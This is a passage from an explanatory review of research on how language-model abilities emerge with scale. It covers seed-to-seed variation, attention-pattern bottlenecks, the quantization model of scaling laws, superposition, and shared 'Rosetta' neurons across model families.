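| Model size | Chance of success | Score of the most common kind of run | Average score over many runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 10% | 5% | 13.5% |
| Second | 40% | 5% | 39% |
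| Third | 60% | 90% | 56% |
| Largest | 95% | 90% | 86% |

The typical run's score jumps from 5% to 90% between the second and third sizes, while the average climbs steadily. The jump occurs there because the chance of success crosses 50%, even though it rises by only 20 percentage points, less than at either of the other two steps. No run scores anywhere near the averages at the two middle sizes, 39% and 56%.

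A researcher who trains one model at each of four sizes sees only four random outcomes. Multiplying the probabilities of those outcomes gives the share of such studies that would report that combination.

| What the four runs show | Share of studies |
|---|---|
| A single jump at the second size | 20.5% |
| A single jump at the third size | 30.8% |
| A single jump at the largest size | 20.5% |
| Success at one size and failure at a larger one | 24.8% |
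| Success at every size | 2.3% |
| Failure at every size | 1.1% |

Nearly three quarters of the studies would find a clean threshold, but its location would vary from study to study. Another quarter would find that a larger model lacked an ability that a smaller one had.

The addition results followed this pattern. As models grew, the most common accuracy across runs rose sharply at one size, while the average rose more smoothly. Zhao and colleagues also looked at the runs that got more than 20% of the sums right. The share of these runs and their average accuracy both rose gradually, except at one step.

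### Minimum capacity

The exception was the step from two layers to three, where highly successful runs suddenly appeared. When Zhao and colleagues varied width instead, the same thing happened at two heads per layer. They interpret these points as the minimum capacity for the task, the smallest size at which training can succeed. Only larger models succeeded in most runs.

The smallest model size that can learn an ability can be far below the size at which typical runs show a jump. In the worked example, one run in ten succeeds at the smallest size tested, so models of that size have enough capacity. Someone who saw only typical runs would place the threshold two sizes higher.

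One-layer models trained to count are a clear example of models below the minimum. At every width, they were almost perfect on sequences of the length they had trained on, but all of them failed on sequences twice as long. More width didn't help, so they lacked depth rather than parameters in general.

The number of runs limits how reliable an estimate of minimum capacity can be. If 200 runs all fail, the true chance of success could still be as high as about 1.5%.

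Growth can also make a model less likely to gain an ability over some range of sizes. As Zhao and colleagues widened the counting models, average accuracy fell and then recovered. The runs that scored above 50% kept improving with width. The drop in the average therefore came from fewer runs learning to generalize at the intermediate widths.

### Multiple choice and grammar

Training dozens of large language models from scratch would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it with open Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then trained the whole network further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a 57-subject exam. They repeated this 80 times for each setting in the main experiments.

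When MMLU questions made up 5% of the training text, most of the smaller models scored close to zero, far below the 25% expected from guessing, because they failed to give valid multiple-choice answers. At 10%, the runs split into one group near zero and another at 25% or above. Once the share exceeded 20%, every run scored around the guessing level or better. The larger model reached that level in every run at a 10% share. The runs therefore differed mainly in whether they had learned to answer in the required format, which also explains part of the difference between the large Chinchilla model and the smaller ones.

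Across the 80 smaller models trained with 10% questions, the distribution of loss on the MMLU answers also had more than one peak, and a statistical test rejected a single peak (p < 0.001). The distribution of loss on the training text had one smooth peak, so the training loss alone would not have shown that the runs had split.

This experiment is a weaker test than 80 full training runs would be. Outside the reset layers, all the runs started with the same pretrained weights, which came from a model that could already answer multiple-choice questions. The experiment therefore measures how reliably a partly reset model relearns a skill. The larger model made five passes over its training data and the smaller one made two, so the larger model's greater reliability may not be due to size alone.

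In a third experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small models from scratch to turn statements such as "The dog that can't swim can run" into questions such as "Can the dog that can't swim run?" The correct rule moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front. A simpler rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first, which gives the ungrammatical "Can't the dog that swim can run?" Both rules gave the right answer on every question in the training data, and only the test contained sentences for which the two rules gave different answers.

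With three layers, the 80 models scored around 70% and applied neither rule consistently. With six layers, most scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the simpler rule. The larger models were more systematic here, and the seed affected their behavior more. Both kinds of model would have scored nearly 100% on a test made of sentences like those in training.

### When each Pythia run gains an ability

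Zhao and colleagues looked at finished models. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracked when each run gained an ability during training, using the ten runs available at each of the five smaller Pythia sizes. In one task, the prompt gives a string of digits and then repeats all but its last digit, which the model has to supply. The other tasks are completing a repeated word, continuing a numbered list and choosing the right name in the sentence about John and Mary.

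The researchers counted an ability as present when the correct token was the model's most probable next token. For each run that had the ability at the end of training, they found the first checkpoint that got the answer right. They took the midpoint between that checkpoint and the one before it as the point of emergence.

On the digit task, some of the smallest models never succeeded, while all ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did. Runs of the same size gained the ability at very different times, and larger models gained it earlier on average. Within a run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighboring checkpoints. Since the answer is one token and probability is a continuous measure, the length of the answer can't explain this jump.

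Training runs of the same size can end with different abilities because of random variation in when each run learns them. If half the runs would gain an ability before training stops and the other half would need longer training, half the finished models will have it. Larger models learn sooner on average, so more of them gain the ability before training stops.

Chance affects some abilities much more than others. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 two-layer transformers with identical settings on an artificial language. All of them learned to copy repeated patterns, after between 5,650 and 7,400 updates, a ratio of only 1.3. The equation that Aoyama and colleagues fitted for induction heads would predict the same time for all 30, which wouldn't be far wrong for a skill like this. Aoyama and colleagues also found no detectable effect of model size, which seems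 to conflict with the earlier emergence in larger Pythia models. But Aoyama and colleagues timed the formation of the heads, whereas Baherwani and colleagues timed when the model first ranked the right answer above every other token, which may require more than the heads.

### Moving attention patterns back in time

Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that answered correctly with the one just before it, to see what changed inside the network at the jump. They focused on each head's attention pattern, which is how strongly the head attends to each position in the text.

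The experiment had three steps:

1. The researchers ran the later checkpoint on the prompt and recorded every head's attention pattern.
2. They ran the earlier checkpoint on the same prompt, forcing one head at a time to use its later pattern, and measured how much the probability of the correct token rose.
3. They selected the 16 heads with the largest effects and forced all of them to use their later patterns at once.

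With the 16 patterns in place, the earlier checkpoint recovered most of the difference in performance. In the digit task, the model needed two of the important heads to change. One went from spreading its attention almost evenly to attending to the previous token, and the other started attending to the token to copy.

This is causal evidence because the researchers changed only the attention patterns and kept everything else from the earlier checkpoint, including the information the heads copied and the MLPs that processed it. Better patterns would have helped little if the rest of the model had not already been able to use the right information. Attention was therefore the bottleneck, at least for the last stretch before the jump. The other parts may have taken much longer to develop, and the experiment doesn't show when they became ready.

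Two choices probably make the effect look cleaner than it is. The researchers picked the 16 heads by their effect on one prompt, then used the same prompt to show the combined effect. They also left out heads that had only shifted attention toward the first token of the prompt, a common pattern that is hard to interpret.

Each task also consisted of a single prompt, because different prompts for the same task became solvable at different times. All ten of the 410-million-parameter runs solved the main digit prompt, but only seven solved every prompt in a follow-up test of copying. In those seven runs, the sets of heads important for any two prompts overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% for heads picked at random. In one run the overlap was 7%, hardly more than chance. So the point when one prompt becomes solvable doesn't quite mark when a model learns to copy in general.

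### Why some attention patterns are hard to find

Natural text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues built artificial tasks that have one. In one task, the model reads 16 random bits and predicts 16 more. Each output bit depends on three particular input bits, and is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. For example, if an output bit depends on the second, seventh and eleventh input bits, and these are 1, 0 and 1, that output bit is 0.

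If an output bit depends on the second, seventh and eleventh input bits, a model that uses only the second and seventh can do no better than chance. Training loss therefore stayed flat for long periods and then dropped as the model learned one output bit after another. In one drop that the researchers examined closely, two heads had together narrowed their attention to the inputs for a single output bit. Models with different seeds learned the output bits in different orders and at different times.

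The researchers then varied the number of input bits and how many of them mattered. With 8 inputs, the models could learn every version. With 16, they did worst when about half the inputs mattered, and with 32 they nearly always failed within 10,000 updates unless each output depended on one input or on all of them. Difficulty rose with the number of ways to choose which inputs matter. There are 70 ways to choose 4 inputs from 8, 12,870 ways to choose 8 from 16, and about 600 million ways to choose 16 from 32, but only one way to choose all 32.

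A simple pattern can also be hard to find in a long text. In the other artificial task, each cell in a row depended on three neighboring cells in the previous row. Longer rows lengthened the initial plateau, and with 512 cells per row the models made no progress in 10,000 updates. When the researchers biased the heads toward the right cells, the plateau shrank to about 100 updates at every length. The same kind of bias let models learn the 16-bit task with eight relevant inputs in under 1,000 updates, while unaided models had made almost no progress on it in 10,000.

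More attention heads helped in both tasks, and Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head has an independent chance of finding a useful pattern during training. If that chance were 5%, a model with 8 heads would succeed 34% of the time and one with 32 heads 81% of the time. This would explain why the chance of success can rise gradually with size even though each success is abrupt. But size alone wasn't enough, since models with 8 or 12 layers failed at the 16-bit task that a single layer could learn.

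In these artificial tasks, the right positions to attend to are fixed in advance. Baherwani and colleagues caution that attention patterns may behave differently when the right position depends on the content of the text, as it does for induction heads. Their Pythia models also had fewer than a billion parameters and performed elementary tasks, so it remains open whether attention is the bottleneck for harder skills in much larger models.

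### Forecasting a chance of success

If outcomes vary this much, developers need a forecast that gives the probability that a run of each size will gain the ability, and the score to expect if it does. A single threshold, such as "this ability appears at 10 billion parameters", omits both. Zhao and colleagues also recommend forecasting this way when extrapolating to large models.

Estimating the chance that a training run will gain an ability requires more data than estimating a threshold size. If four out of ten runs succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true chance is about 12% to 74%. With 80 successes in 200 runs, it narrows to roughly 33% to 47%. At a size where one run in ten succeeds, a researcher would need to train 29 models to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. A single small model that lacks a dangerous ability is therefore poor evidence that models of that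 size can't have it.

Repeated runs are feasible mainly for small models, but most of the research uses small models anyway. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws and found that most had trained only models with fewer than a billion parameters. Training more sizes instead of more seeds can also work here, if the sizes are close together and the researcher fits a curve to the chance of success. Successes and failures would then both appear across the range of sizes where the outcome is uncertain. With widely spaced sizes, the results would look like a threshold.

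If every model used to fit a curve is below the minimum capacity, all the runs fail and the curve can't show how the chance of success rises. Training one large model also can't confirm or refute a forecast that an ability has a 60% chance of appearing. Forecasters would have to make such predictions for many abilities and check whether about 60% of those given a 60% chance appeared. Even this test fails if the abilities all depend on the same circuit, because chance in a single run would then decide them all together.

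## How many small jumps can add up to a smooth loss curve

Olah suggested in his interview that the smooth fall in loss might be the sum of many small, abrupt gains. Two years later, *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a mathematical model. The paper proposes that a language model's knowledge comes in discrete units, each of which a network either has or lacks. It calls these units quanta, after Max Planck's packets of energy. A quantum might be a fact, an algorithm for addition or a small skill such as continuing a numbered list. Induction heads, which form at similar token counts in models of very different sizes, are a good candidate for a quantum.

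The model makes three assumptions:

1. A network has either learned a unit or not, and its loss depends only on which units it has learned.
2. Some units reduce the loss more than others, and networks learn the most useful ones first. A larger network therefore has all the units of a smaller one, plus some more.
3. The frequencies with which predictions depend on the units follow a power law.

### From frequencies to a scaling law

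Rank the units by how often they are useful, so that k = 1 is the most common. The share of tokens whose prediction depends on unit k is

p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1),

where ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^−(α+1) over all ranks, which makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose each token depends on just one unit, and the loss on that token is b before the network learns the unit and a afterwards. A network that has learned the first n units still has loss b on every token that needs a later one. Its average loss is

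L_n = a + (b − a)·(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …) ≈ a + (b − a)·n^−α / (α·ζ(α+1)).

The second step replaces the sum with the integral of k^−(α+1) from n upward, which is n^−α/α. The floor is a, and the reducible loss, the part above the floor, falls as n^−α.

To turn this into a law for model size, suppose every unit takes the same number of parameters, C. A network with N parameters then has room for n = N/C units, and its reducible loss falls as N^−α.

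For data, suppose a network needs τ examples of a unit to learn it. A training set of D examples contains about D·p_k examples of unit k, so the last unit the network learns is unit n, where D·p_n = τ. Since p_n is proportional to n^−(α+1), n grows as D^(1/(α+1)), and the reducible loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). This exponent is always smaller than the one for parameters, because each new unit needs the same number of parameters as the last but is rarer, so it takes more text to supply τ examples of it.

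### A worked example

Michaud and colleagues measured α = 0.083 on the first six models in the Pythia family (the seventh didn't fit the curve). Nobody knows how many parameters a unit takes up, so the 100,000 used here is only an illustration. At 100,000 parameters per unit, the unit of rank 1,000 appears when the model reaches 100 million parameters.

| Parameters | Units learned | Tokens that need the newest unit | Reducible loss remaining |
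|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 100 | 1 in 1,900 | 65% |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 1 in 22,000 | 54% |
| 1 billion | 10,000 | 1 in 270,000 | 44% |

Each tenfold increase in parameters lowers the reducible loss by 17%, and halving it would take about 4,200 times as many parameters. When the network learns the unit of rank 1,000, the reducible loss falls by less than 0.01%. That drop is too small to see on the overall curve, but the network now succeeds on the one token in 22,000 that needs this unit, where it previously failed.

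How much the loss falls depends heavily on α. The Pythia value is close to the 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues found with a formula that has no floor. But the quantization model describes the loss above the floor, for which the corrected Chinchilla formula gives an exponent of 0.348. With this value, ten times the parameters would remove 55% of the reducible loss, and about seven times as many would halve it. The unit of rank 1,000 would still appear at 100 million parameters, because that depends only on C.

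### What the model can forecast

The model predicts that language models learn the most frequent units first. Michaud and colleagues suggest that one could forecast when an ability will appear by estimating how often it would help predict the training text. With α = 0.083, a unit ten times rarer than another has a rank number 8.4 times as large, so learning it takes a language model 8.4 times as large.

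This is hard to apply to a skill that worries people, such as finding security flaws in software, because the model doesn't identify the units the skill depends on or their ranks. Counting documents about security wouldn't give the relevant frequency, which is how often a unit lowers the loss, since the same unit may also be useful in ordinary programming or detective stories. A tenfold error in that frequency would make the forecast size wrong by a factor of 8.4, even if someone had measured C.

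The model can also fit almost any curve after the fact. Scores should jump if a task depends on one unit, or on several with similar ranks, and rise gradually if its units are spread over many ranks. Unless researchers identify the units beforehand, neither shape is evidence for or against the model.

### The evidence from parity tasks and Pythia

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on data built to have the right structure. They combined 500 parity problems like those in the attention experiments described earlier. Each problem had its own three bits out of 100, and the answer depended on whether an odd number of them were 1. Extra bits indicated which problem to solve. The problems' frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4, so the most common appeared about 6,000 times as often as the rarest.

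Small networks with 10 to 500 neurons learned the problems roughly in order of frequency. Each problem had an approximate network size below which networks failed to learn it and above which they solved it, but the average loss still fell along a smooth power law. This shows that many jumps can produce a scaling law, at least when the data consist of separate problems with power-law frequencies.

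Even here the exponents didn't quite match the theory. The time needed to learn a problem grew more slowly with its rarity than expected, so the exponent for training steps was about 0.45 instead of the predicted 0.29. Results were also noisier across network sizes than across amounts of data. Michaud and colleagues suspect that the initial weights influenced which problems a network learned. If so, frequency alone doesn't determine the order in which a network learns them.

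The evidence from language models is less clear. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models on about 10 million individual tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, as expected if the prediction depended on a single unit, but on most it improved at several sizes. This fits the theory if most tokens depend on many units. A process with no discrete units would also explain it, and the researchers concede that this explanation might be simpler. They also had only one run per size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise.

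They then tried to find the units directly. For each of 10,000 tokens, they calculated the gradient, the direction in which training would adjust the weights to predict that token better. Tokens with similar gradients probably rely on the same parts of the network, so the researchers grouped them. Many of the clusters made sense. One contained number sequences in which the model had to supply the next number.

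If the theory is right, cluster sizes should fall with rank at a slope of about −1.08 on a log-log plot. The measured slope was −1.24, and Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. When they tested the method on the parity problems, where they knew the true slope was −1.4, it gave about −1.1. The method is therefore too imprecise to distinguish −1.08 from the −1.35 that the corrected Chinchilla exponent implies. The tokens also came only from text that the smallest Pythia model already predicted almost perfectly, so the clusters are weak evidence about the units that larger models add.

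The relation the theory predicts between the two exponents can also be checked. Hoffmann and colleagues originally reported exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, and the theory's prediction for data was fairly close, at 0.25. The corrected fit gives 0.348 for parameters and 0.366 for data. The theory now predicts 0.26 for data, which is no longer close. Michaud and colleagues had already judged the exponents from different studies too messy to settle whether the relation holds, and they acknowledge that real networks trade parameters against data in ways their model ignores.

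### Skills that need several units at once

The derivation treats units as independent, but many skills combine several. If a skill needs all three of the units ranked 100, 1,000 and 10,000, a model gains it only when it learns the rarest one. In the worked example, that would happen at a billion parameters, although a model with 100 million already has the other two.

*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) studied such combinations in diffusion models, which generate images. Each image showed a circle or triangle that was red or blue and large or small. The models trained on some of the eight combinations and then had to draw the others. They learned to draw combinations that differed from the training images in one property before those that differed in two, and the ability to draw a new combination appeared suddenly.

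The researchers scored each image by multiplying the probabilities that its shape, color and size were right. The same arithmetic makes exact-match scores jump on long sums, so the jumps look sudden partly because of the scoring method. They also occurred during training rather than between model sizes, and Okawa and colleagues caution against applying the results directly to large modern models.

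In a different account, combined skills arrive gradually. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) assumes that understanding any passage requires k skills drawn at random from a long list. A model's competence at a skill is the fraction of passages involving that skill on which it answers questions correctly, so it can be anywhere from 0 to 1. Competence at a pair of skills is defined the same way, using passages that require both.

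Their main result is that halving the reducible loss brings competence at pairs of skills at least up to the level that single skills had before. Halving it again does the same for groups of four. To see why, suppose a model gets 10% of passages wrong. If passages are joined in twos, about 20% of the joined passages contain a mistake. A larger model that halves the error rate to 5% gets about 10% of the joined passages wrong, the same rate as the smaller model on single ones. Each joined passage uses twice as many skills, which can be regrouped as pairs, and some graph theory then gives the result for pairs of skills.

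Arora and Goyal estimate that a tenfold increase in parameters and data halves the reducible loss. A list of 1,000 skills contains about 500,000 pairs and 41 billion groups of four, and with a longer list most groups would never occur in the training text. A model that handles even a tenth of those groups must therefore be combining skills in ways it has never seen. This is a safety concern because a model could learn to combine skills dangerously without any example of that combination in its training data.

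The result depends on the strong assumptions that errors on the questions closely track the reducible loss and that the skills in each passage are drawn at random. The theory predicts that common skills tend to improve sooner than rare ones. But it can't predict how quickly the loss falls within a specialized field such as mathematics, so it also can't predict how quickly skills improve there.

Whether combined skills appear suddenly depends partly on how we define solving a task. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) treats skills as points in a network and counts a task as solved only if paths connect all the skills it needs. This definition produces a phase transition like the one in random networks. When each point has fewer than one link on average, the largest connected group contains a negligible share of the points, but at an average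 of two links it contains about 80%. A small increase in learning can therefore connect many skills at once.

### Why small models lose rare skills

In the quantization model, a small network lacks rare units because it has run out of capacity. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) examines how units compete for that capacity and concludes that frequency isn't the only factor that determines which ones the network learns.

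Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, the model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens has 0.157 nats of reducible loss. Unlimited data would remove the data term from a smaller model's loss but not the parameter term, so the smaller model would need at least 11 billion parameters to match the larger one. If the formula holds that far, there is something in the text that a model below that size can't learn, however long it trains.

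Huang and colleagues analyzed a simple network that learns several regression tasks at once. Each task has many features of decreasing strength, and the network has room for only a limited number of them. They prove that the best network keeps the features with the highest utility, which is the task's frequency multiplied by the feature's strength.

Suppose one task makes up 10% of the data and another 1%, and each has features of strength 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Multiplying strength by frequency gives the common task's features utilities of 0.1, 0.025, 0.011 and 0.006, while the rare task's best feature has 0.01. A network with room for three features uses them all for the common task and learns nothing about the rare one. With room for four, it learns the rare task's best feature before the common task's fourth. When a skill appears therefore depends on how complicated the more common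 skills are, as well as on its own frequency.

Small networks start to learn rare tasks but don't retain them. Each example of a rare task adjusts the network's weights, but updates for common tasks overwrite the adjustment before the next example arrives. A larger network has nearly finished learning the common tasks, so their updates are weak and the network can build on what it learned from the last example of a rare task.

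Huang and colleagues checked this in language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 210 billion tokens. They inserted two artificial tasks into ordinary text: comparing tokens according to a hidden order, and modular addition with tokens standing for numbers. They varied the tasks' frequency from roughly 1,000 examples in every batch to one example every ten batches. Models learned the more frequent versions earlier, and only the larger models learned the rare ones. This is better evidence than the clusters that models learn tasks in order of frequency, because the researchers set the frequencies.

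Another experiment kept the total number of comparison examples the same but delivered them in bursts up to 100 batches apart. Longer gaps led to worse performance. In the 20-million-parameter model, updates from ordinary text often pointed along the direction that mattered for the task, so they kept disturbing it. In the billion-parameter model, these updates were almost perpendicular to that direction.

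Training stopped after about 50,000 updates, so the smaller models might have learned the rare tasks with more training. Huang and colleagues also didn't vary task complexity in the language models, so only the simple network supports the complexity half of the utility rule. Still, the results suggest that a developer can change the model size at which a skill appears by changing the training mixture, and possibly just by changing the order of the data.

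### Smooth loss without discrete units

Two other theories reproduce the scaling laws without requiring a model to learn anything all at once. In *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features* (Sous and Winer, 2026), a linear model is limited by its training data, which may not contain the rarer features. The model has no information about the missing features, however many parameters it has. For example, if the feature of rank j occurs with probability 1/j², a million training examples will contain only about 1,800 different features.

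This gives separate exponents for parameters and data, which depend on how quickly features become rarer and how quickly they become weaker. If rare features are as strong as common ones, the exponents are α and α/(α+1), the same pair the quantization model predicts. Measuring these exponents therefore can't show whether learning is discrete.

Sous and Winer found that the gap between the exponents persisted in a small nonlinear network, but they haven't tested transformers. They cite Hoffmann and colleagues as evidence that the exponents differ in practice. But their theory requires the data exponent to be smaller when features are sparse enough, and in the corrected fit it is slightly larger.

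Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, depart further from the idea of units. They trained a small network to compress a long list of features into m dimensions and then reconstruct them. They controlled how much superposition the network used by adjusting weight decay.

With weak superposition, the network stored the most common features cleanly and ignored the rest. The loss was the total contribution of the ignored features, and it followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did, as in the quantization model. With strong superposition, the network stored every feature, but their directions overlapped, so each active feature slightly disturbed the readings of the others. The loss came from this interference and fell roughly as 1/m for a wide range of frequency distributions.

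Two random directions in a space of m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m. With 1,000 dimensions, the average squared overlap is 0.001, so a typical overlap is about 0.032. Doubling the width to 2,000 halves the squared overlap, and so halves the interference between features. As the network grows, all the features therefore become a little clearer together, rather than one after another.

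Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The overlaps between the output vectors for different tokens shrank roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width, and the part of the loss that depends on size fell as 1/m to the power 0.91 ± 0.04. They inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 for Chinchilla. The theory predicts an exponent near 1 from geometry, so measured loss curves test it more strictly than they test the quantization model, which takes its α from the measured curve.

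The comparison is less direct than the close match suggests. Larger models are deeper as well as wider, and Liu and colleagues have to assume that the loss from the extra layers falls in step with the loss from width. They treat tokens as the features, although models also represent many other things. They also left out the layers where circuits such as those for addition operate. Those circuits could still form abruptly while the overall loss falls smoothly for geometric reasons, in which case the smooth curve would contain no information about the jumps.

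### Observations that would separate the theories

The most direct test of the quantization model against strong superposition would be to train several families of models on texts with different balances of common and rare material. If loss is a sum of discrete units, its exponent should change with that balance. If loss comes from strong superposition, the exponent for width should stay near 1 unless rare features become very rare. Liu and colleagues have seen the second pattern in their small network, but a language model might behave differently.

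The timing experiment by Huang and colleagues counts against the simplest version of the quantization model. If learning a unit required only a fixed number of examples, it wouldn't matter whether they came steadily or in bursts. Michaud and colleagues' theory could be changed so that the required number depends on the gap between examples and the model's size, but then frequency alone would no longer determine the order in which units are learned.

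Inserting a rare skill at a known frequency would also help show whether small models have a weak version of what larger models have. Under strong superposition, small models should contain a faint, noisy trace of the larger models' features that grows clearer with width, whereas if skills are discrete units, there should be no trace below some size and a working skill above it. The models that Huang and colleagues trained are too widely spaced in size to test this, with a 15-fold gap between 20 million and 300 million parameters.

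Such a test needs several seeds at each model size. Michaud and colleagues propose averaging the loss on a token over many seeds and checking whether it falls smoothly or drops at one size. But an average can hide a split between successful and failed runs, as it did in the long-addition experiments by Zhao and colleagues, so the full spread of results would be more informative. Two separate groups of losses on a token at intermediate sizes would support a discrete unit, even if the average declines smoothly. A single group that shifts steadily as models grow would favor the smooth theories. The ten runs available at each of five small Pythia sizes would be enough for a first attempt.

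## How interpretable neurons multiply as models grow

Theories of smooth loss describe features that nobody observes directly. Neurons are easier to observe, so researchers can compare models of different sizes by counting the neurons that seem to respond to a single coherent thing. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) found that the number of neurons in one such group grows as a power law in model size, but more slowly than model size itself.

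They counted *Rosetta neurons*, which behave much like a neuron in an independently trained model. Two separately trained models are unlikely to learn the same accidental mixture of meanings, so a neuron that appears in both probably represents a real pattern in the data.

### Matching neurons between models

To find Rosetta neurons in a pair of language models, the researchers took three steps:

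1. They ran the same text, about 10 million tokens from The Pile, through both models and recorded the activation of every neuron in the MLP layers.
2. They calculated the correlation between each neuron in one model and each neuron in the other. A correlation of 1 means that two neurons' activations rise and fall together, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.
3. They kept a pair only if each neuron was the other's best match.

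Suppose neuron A in the first model correlates most strongly with neuron B in the second, at 0.8. If B correlates at 0.9 with another neuron in the first model, A and B don't count as a pair.

The models came from four families: Pythia, GPT-2, Meta's OPT and Qwen2.5. Each comparison used models of similar size from different families. The smallest had a little over 100 million parameters, and the largest were OPT with 30 billion and Qwen2.5 with 32 billion. Over this range the number of neurons rose from about 40,000 to 2 million. Dravid and colleagues fitted

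R = c·N^α,

where R is the number of Rosetta neurons, N is the average number of neurons in the two models and c is a constant. The exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7 for every combination of families. An exponent below 1 means that the number of shared neurons rises while their share of the network falls. The table shows what happens when the number of neurons grows 50-fold, as it did here.

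| Exponent | Growth in shared neurons | New share, relative to the old one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 times | 14% |
| 0.6 | 10 times | 21% |
| 0.7 | 15 times | 31% |

If the exponent is 0.6 and 4,000 of a small model's 40,000 neurons are shared, a model with 2 million neurons would have about 42,000 shared neurons. The proportion of shared neurons would fall from 10% to about 2%.

The researchers found the same range of exponents when they compared image generators with models that analyze images, at sizes from 80 million to 5 billion parameters. They also found it when they counted only neurons shared by three model families.

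The fits are close, with R² around 0.99, but each language curve has only three to six points. Almost any steadily rising series that short will look straight on a log-log plot. Each family also had only one model at each size, so the results don't show how much the count varies between seeds.

Two controls suggest that the pattern comes from training and isn't an artifact of the matching method. Untrained networks produced few matches, and the number showed no consistent trend with model size. In trained networks, the researchers shuffled one model's activations so that they no longer lined up with the other model's activations on the same text. Each neuron kept the same set of activations, but only about 20 to 100 matches remained, and the number didn't follow a power law.

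The law doesn't hold for every model. The vision model DINOv2 showed a clear trend, but its successor, DINOv3, did not. DINOv3's training includes an extra constraint that keeps its internal activations statistically similar to those from earlier in training, and Dravid and colleagues suspect that this changes how the model organizes features. A law fitted to one training method may fail when developers adopt another.

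### Why the share of common neurons falls

Dravid and colleagues explain the exponent with a model in which features outnumber neurons and compete for them. As in the quantization model, some features reduce the loss more than others. Ranked from most to least important, feature r has importance

w_r ∝ r^−β, with β greater than 1.

The isolation score s_r measures how cleanly a single neuron represents feature r. It is the variance that the feature contributes to the neuron that best represents it, divided by that neuron's variance from all other sources. A score of 3 means that the feature accounts for three quarters of the neuron's variance. A score of 0 means that the feature has no neuron of its own and remains in superposition with others.

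The benefit of isolating a feature is w_r·log(1 + s_r), where w_r is the feature's importance. This formula comes from information theory and describes how much a noisy reading reduces uncertainty about a quantity. Returns diminish as s_r grows, so raising it from 0 to 1 adds 0.69·w_r, while raising it from 10 to 11 adds only 0.09·w_r.

The network also has a limited budget for isolation:

s_1 + s_2 + s_3 + … ≤ κN,

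where κ is a constant. The budget is proportional to the number of neurons because normalization limits their total activity, and every neuron has some background noise.

In the best allocation, a little more isolation is worth the same for every feature that gets any, so w_r/(1 + s_r) is the same for all of them. This gives

1 + s_r = (r_0/r)^β,

where r_0 is the rank at which isolation reaches zero. Adding up the scores shows that the total grows roughly as r_0^β. The total has to match a budget proportional to N, so r_0 grows as N^(1/β).

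A neuron counts as shared if its feature's isolation score exceeds a threshold τ, because above τ the common feature outweighs the mix of other features specific to each model. The number of features above the threshold also grows as N^(1/β), so an exponent of 0.6 corresponds to β of about 1.67.

The arithmetic is simplest with β = 2, which gives an exponent of 0.5, at the bottom of the measured range. With κ = 1, r_0 is then 1 + √N.

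| Rank of the feature | Isolation score with 10,000 neurons | Isolation score with 1 million neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 101 | 10,019 |
| 50 | 3.1 | 400 |
| 200 | 0 | 24 |
| 800 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 3, the smaller network has 50 shared neurons and the larger one has 500. The neurons that both networks isolate become much cleaner in the larger one. The number of features without a neuron of their own also grows, and the remaining neurons have to represent them in mixtures. Dravid and colleagues call this growing contrast the "Neuron Polarization Effect".

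The measured exponent is weak support for this theory, because the researchers didn't measure β independently and some value of β would fit any exponent between 0 and 1. Their simulations reproduced the predicted exponents, but they built the simulated neurons from the theory's own isolation scores. The simulations therefore confirm that the matching method would find the right neurons if the theory were true, but not that real networks allocate neurons this way.

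### When a rare feature gets its own neuron

For a feature of rank r to pass the threshold, the network needs a number of neurons proportional to r^β. If the number of features that pass grows as the 0.6 power of the number of neurons, β is about 1.67, and a feature ten times further down the ranking needs about 46 times as many neurons. It also needs roughly 270 times as many parameters, since parameters grew about 300-fold over the range where neurons grew 50-fold. In the quantization model, where each unit takes up the same number of parameters, a feature ten times further down needs only ten times as many. The two theories describe different events, though, since a network could use a feature long before it has a separate neuron for it.

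The theory also predicts that the network changes gradually, even though a feature enters the count at a single size. In the example with β = 2, the feature of rank 200 starts to separate from the others at about 40,000 neurons but enters the count only when it reaches the threshold of 3, at about 160,000.

This suggests a way to forecast some features. Once a feature has begun to separate, 1 + s_r grows roughly in proportion to the number of neurons, whatever the value of β. According to the theory, the correlation between the two models' neurons for that feature is s/(1 + s) if both isolate it equally well. A pair with a correlation of 0.5 therefore has an isolation score of 1. If the number of neurons doubles, the score should rise to 3 and the correlation to 0.75. Dravid and colleagues don't report tracking individual features across model sizes this way. The method also couldn't forecast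 features whose isolation score is still zero.

### Do shared neurons become more selective?

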